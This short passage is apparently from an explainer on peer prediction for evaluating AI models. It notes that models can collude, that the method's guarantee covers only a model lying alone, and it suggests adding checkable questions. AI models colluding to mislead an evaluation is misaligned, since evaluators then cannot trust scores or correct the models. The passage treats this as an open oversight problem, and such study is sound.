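Models can also collude. The guarantee covers only a participant who lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues list collusion as an unsolved problem. An evaluator who uses peer prediction to compare a new model with older ones should therefore include some questions that proofs or later events can settle. On those questions, the evaluator can check whether the new model scored low because its answer was bad or because it was right and the other models were wrong.
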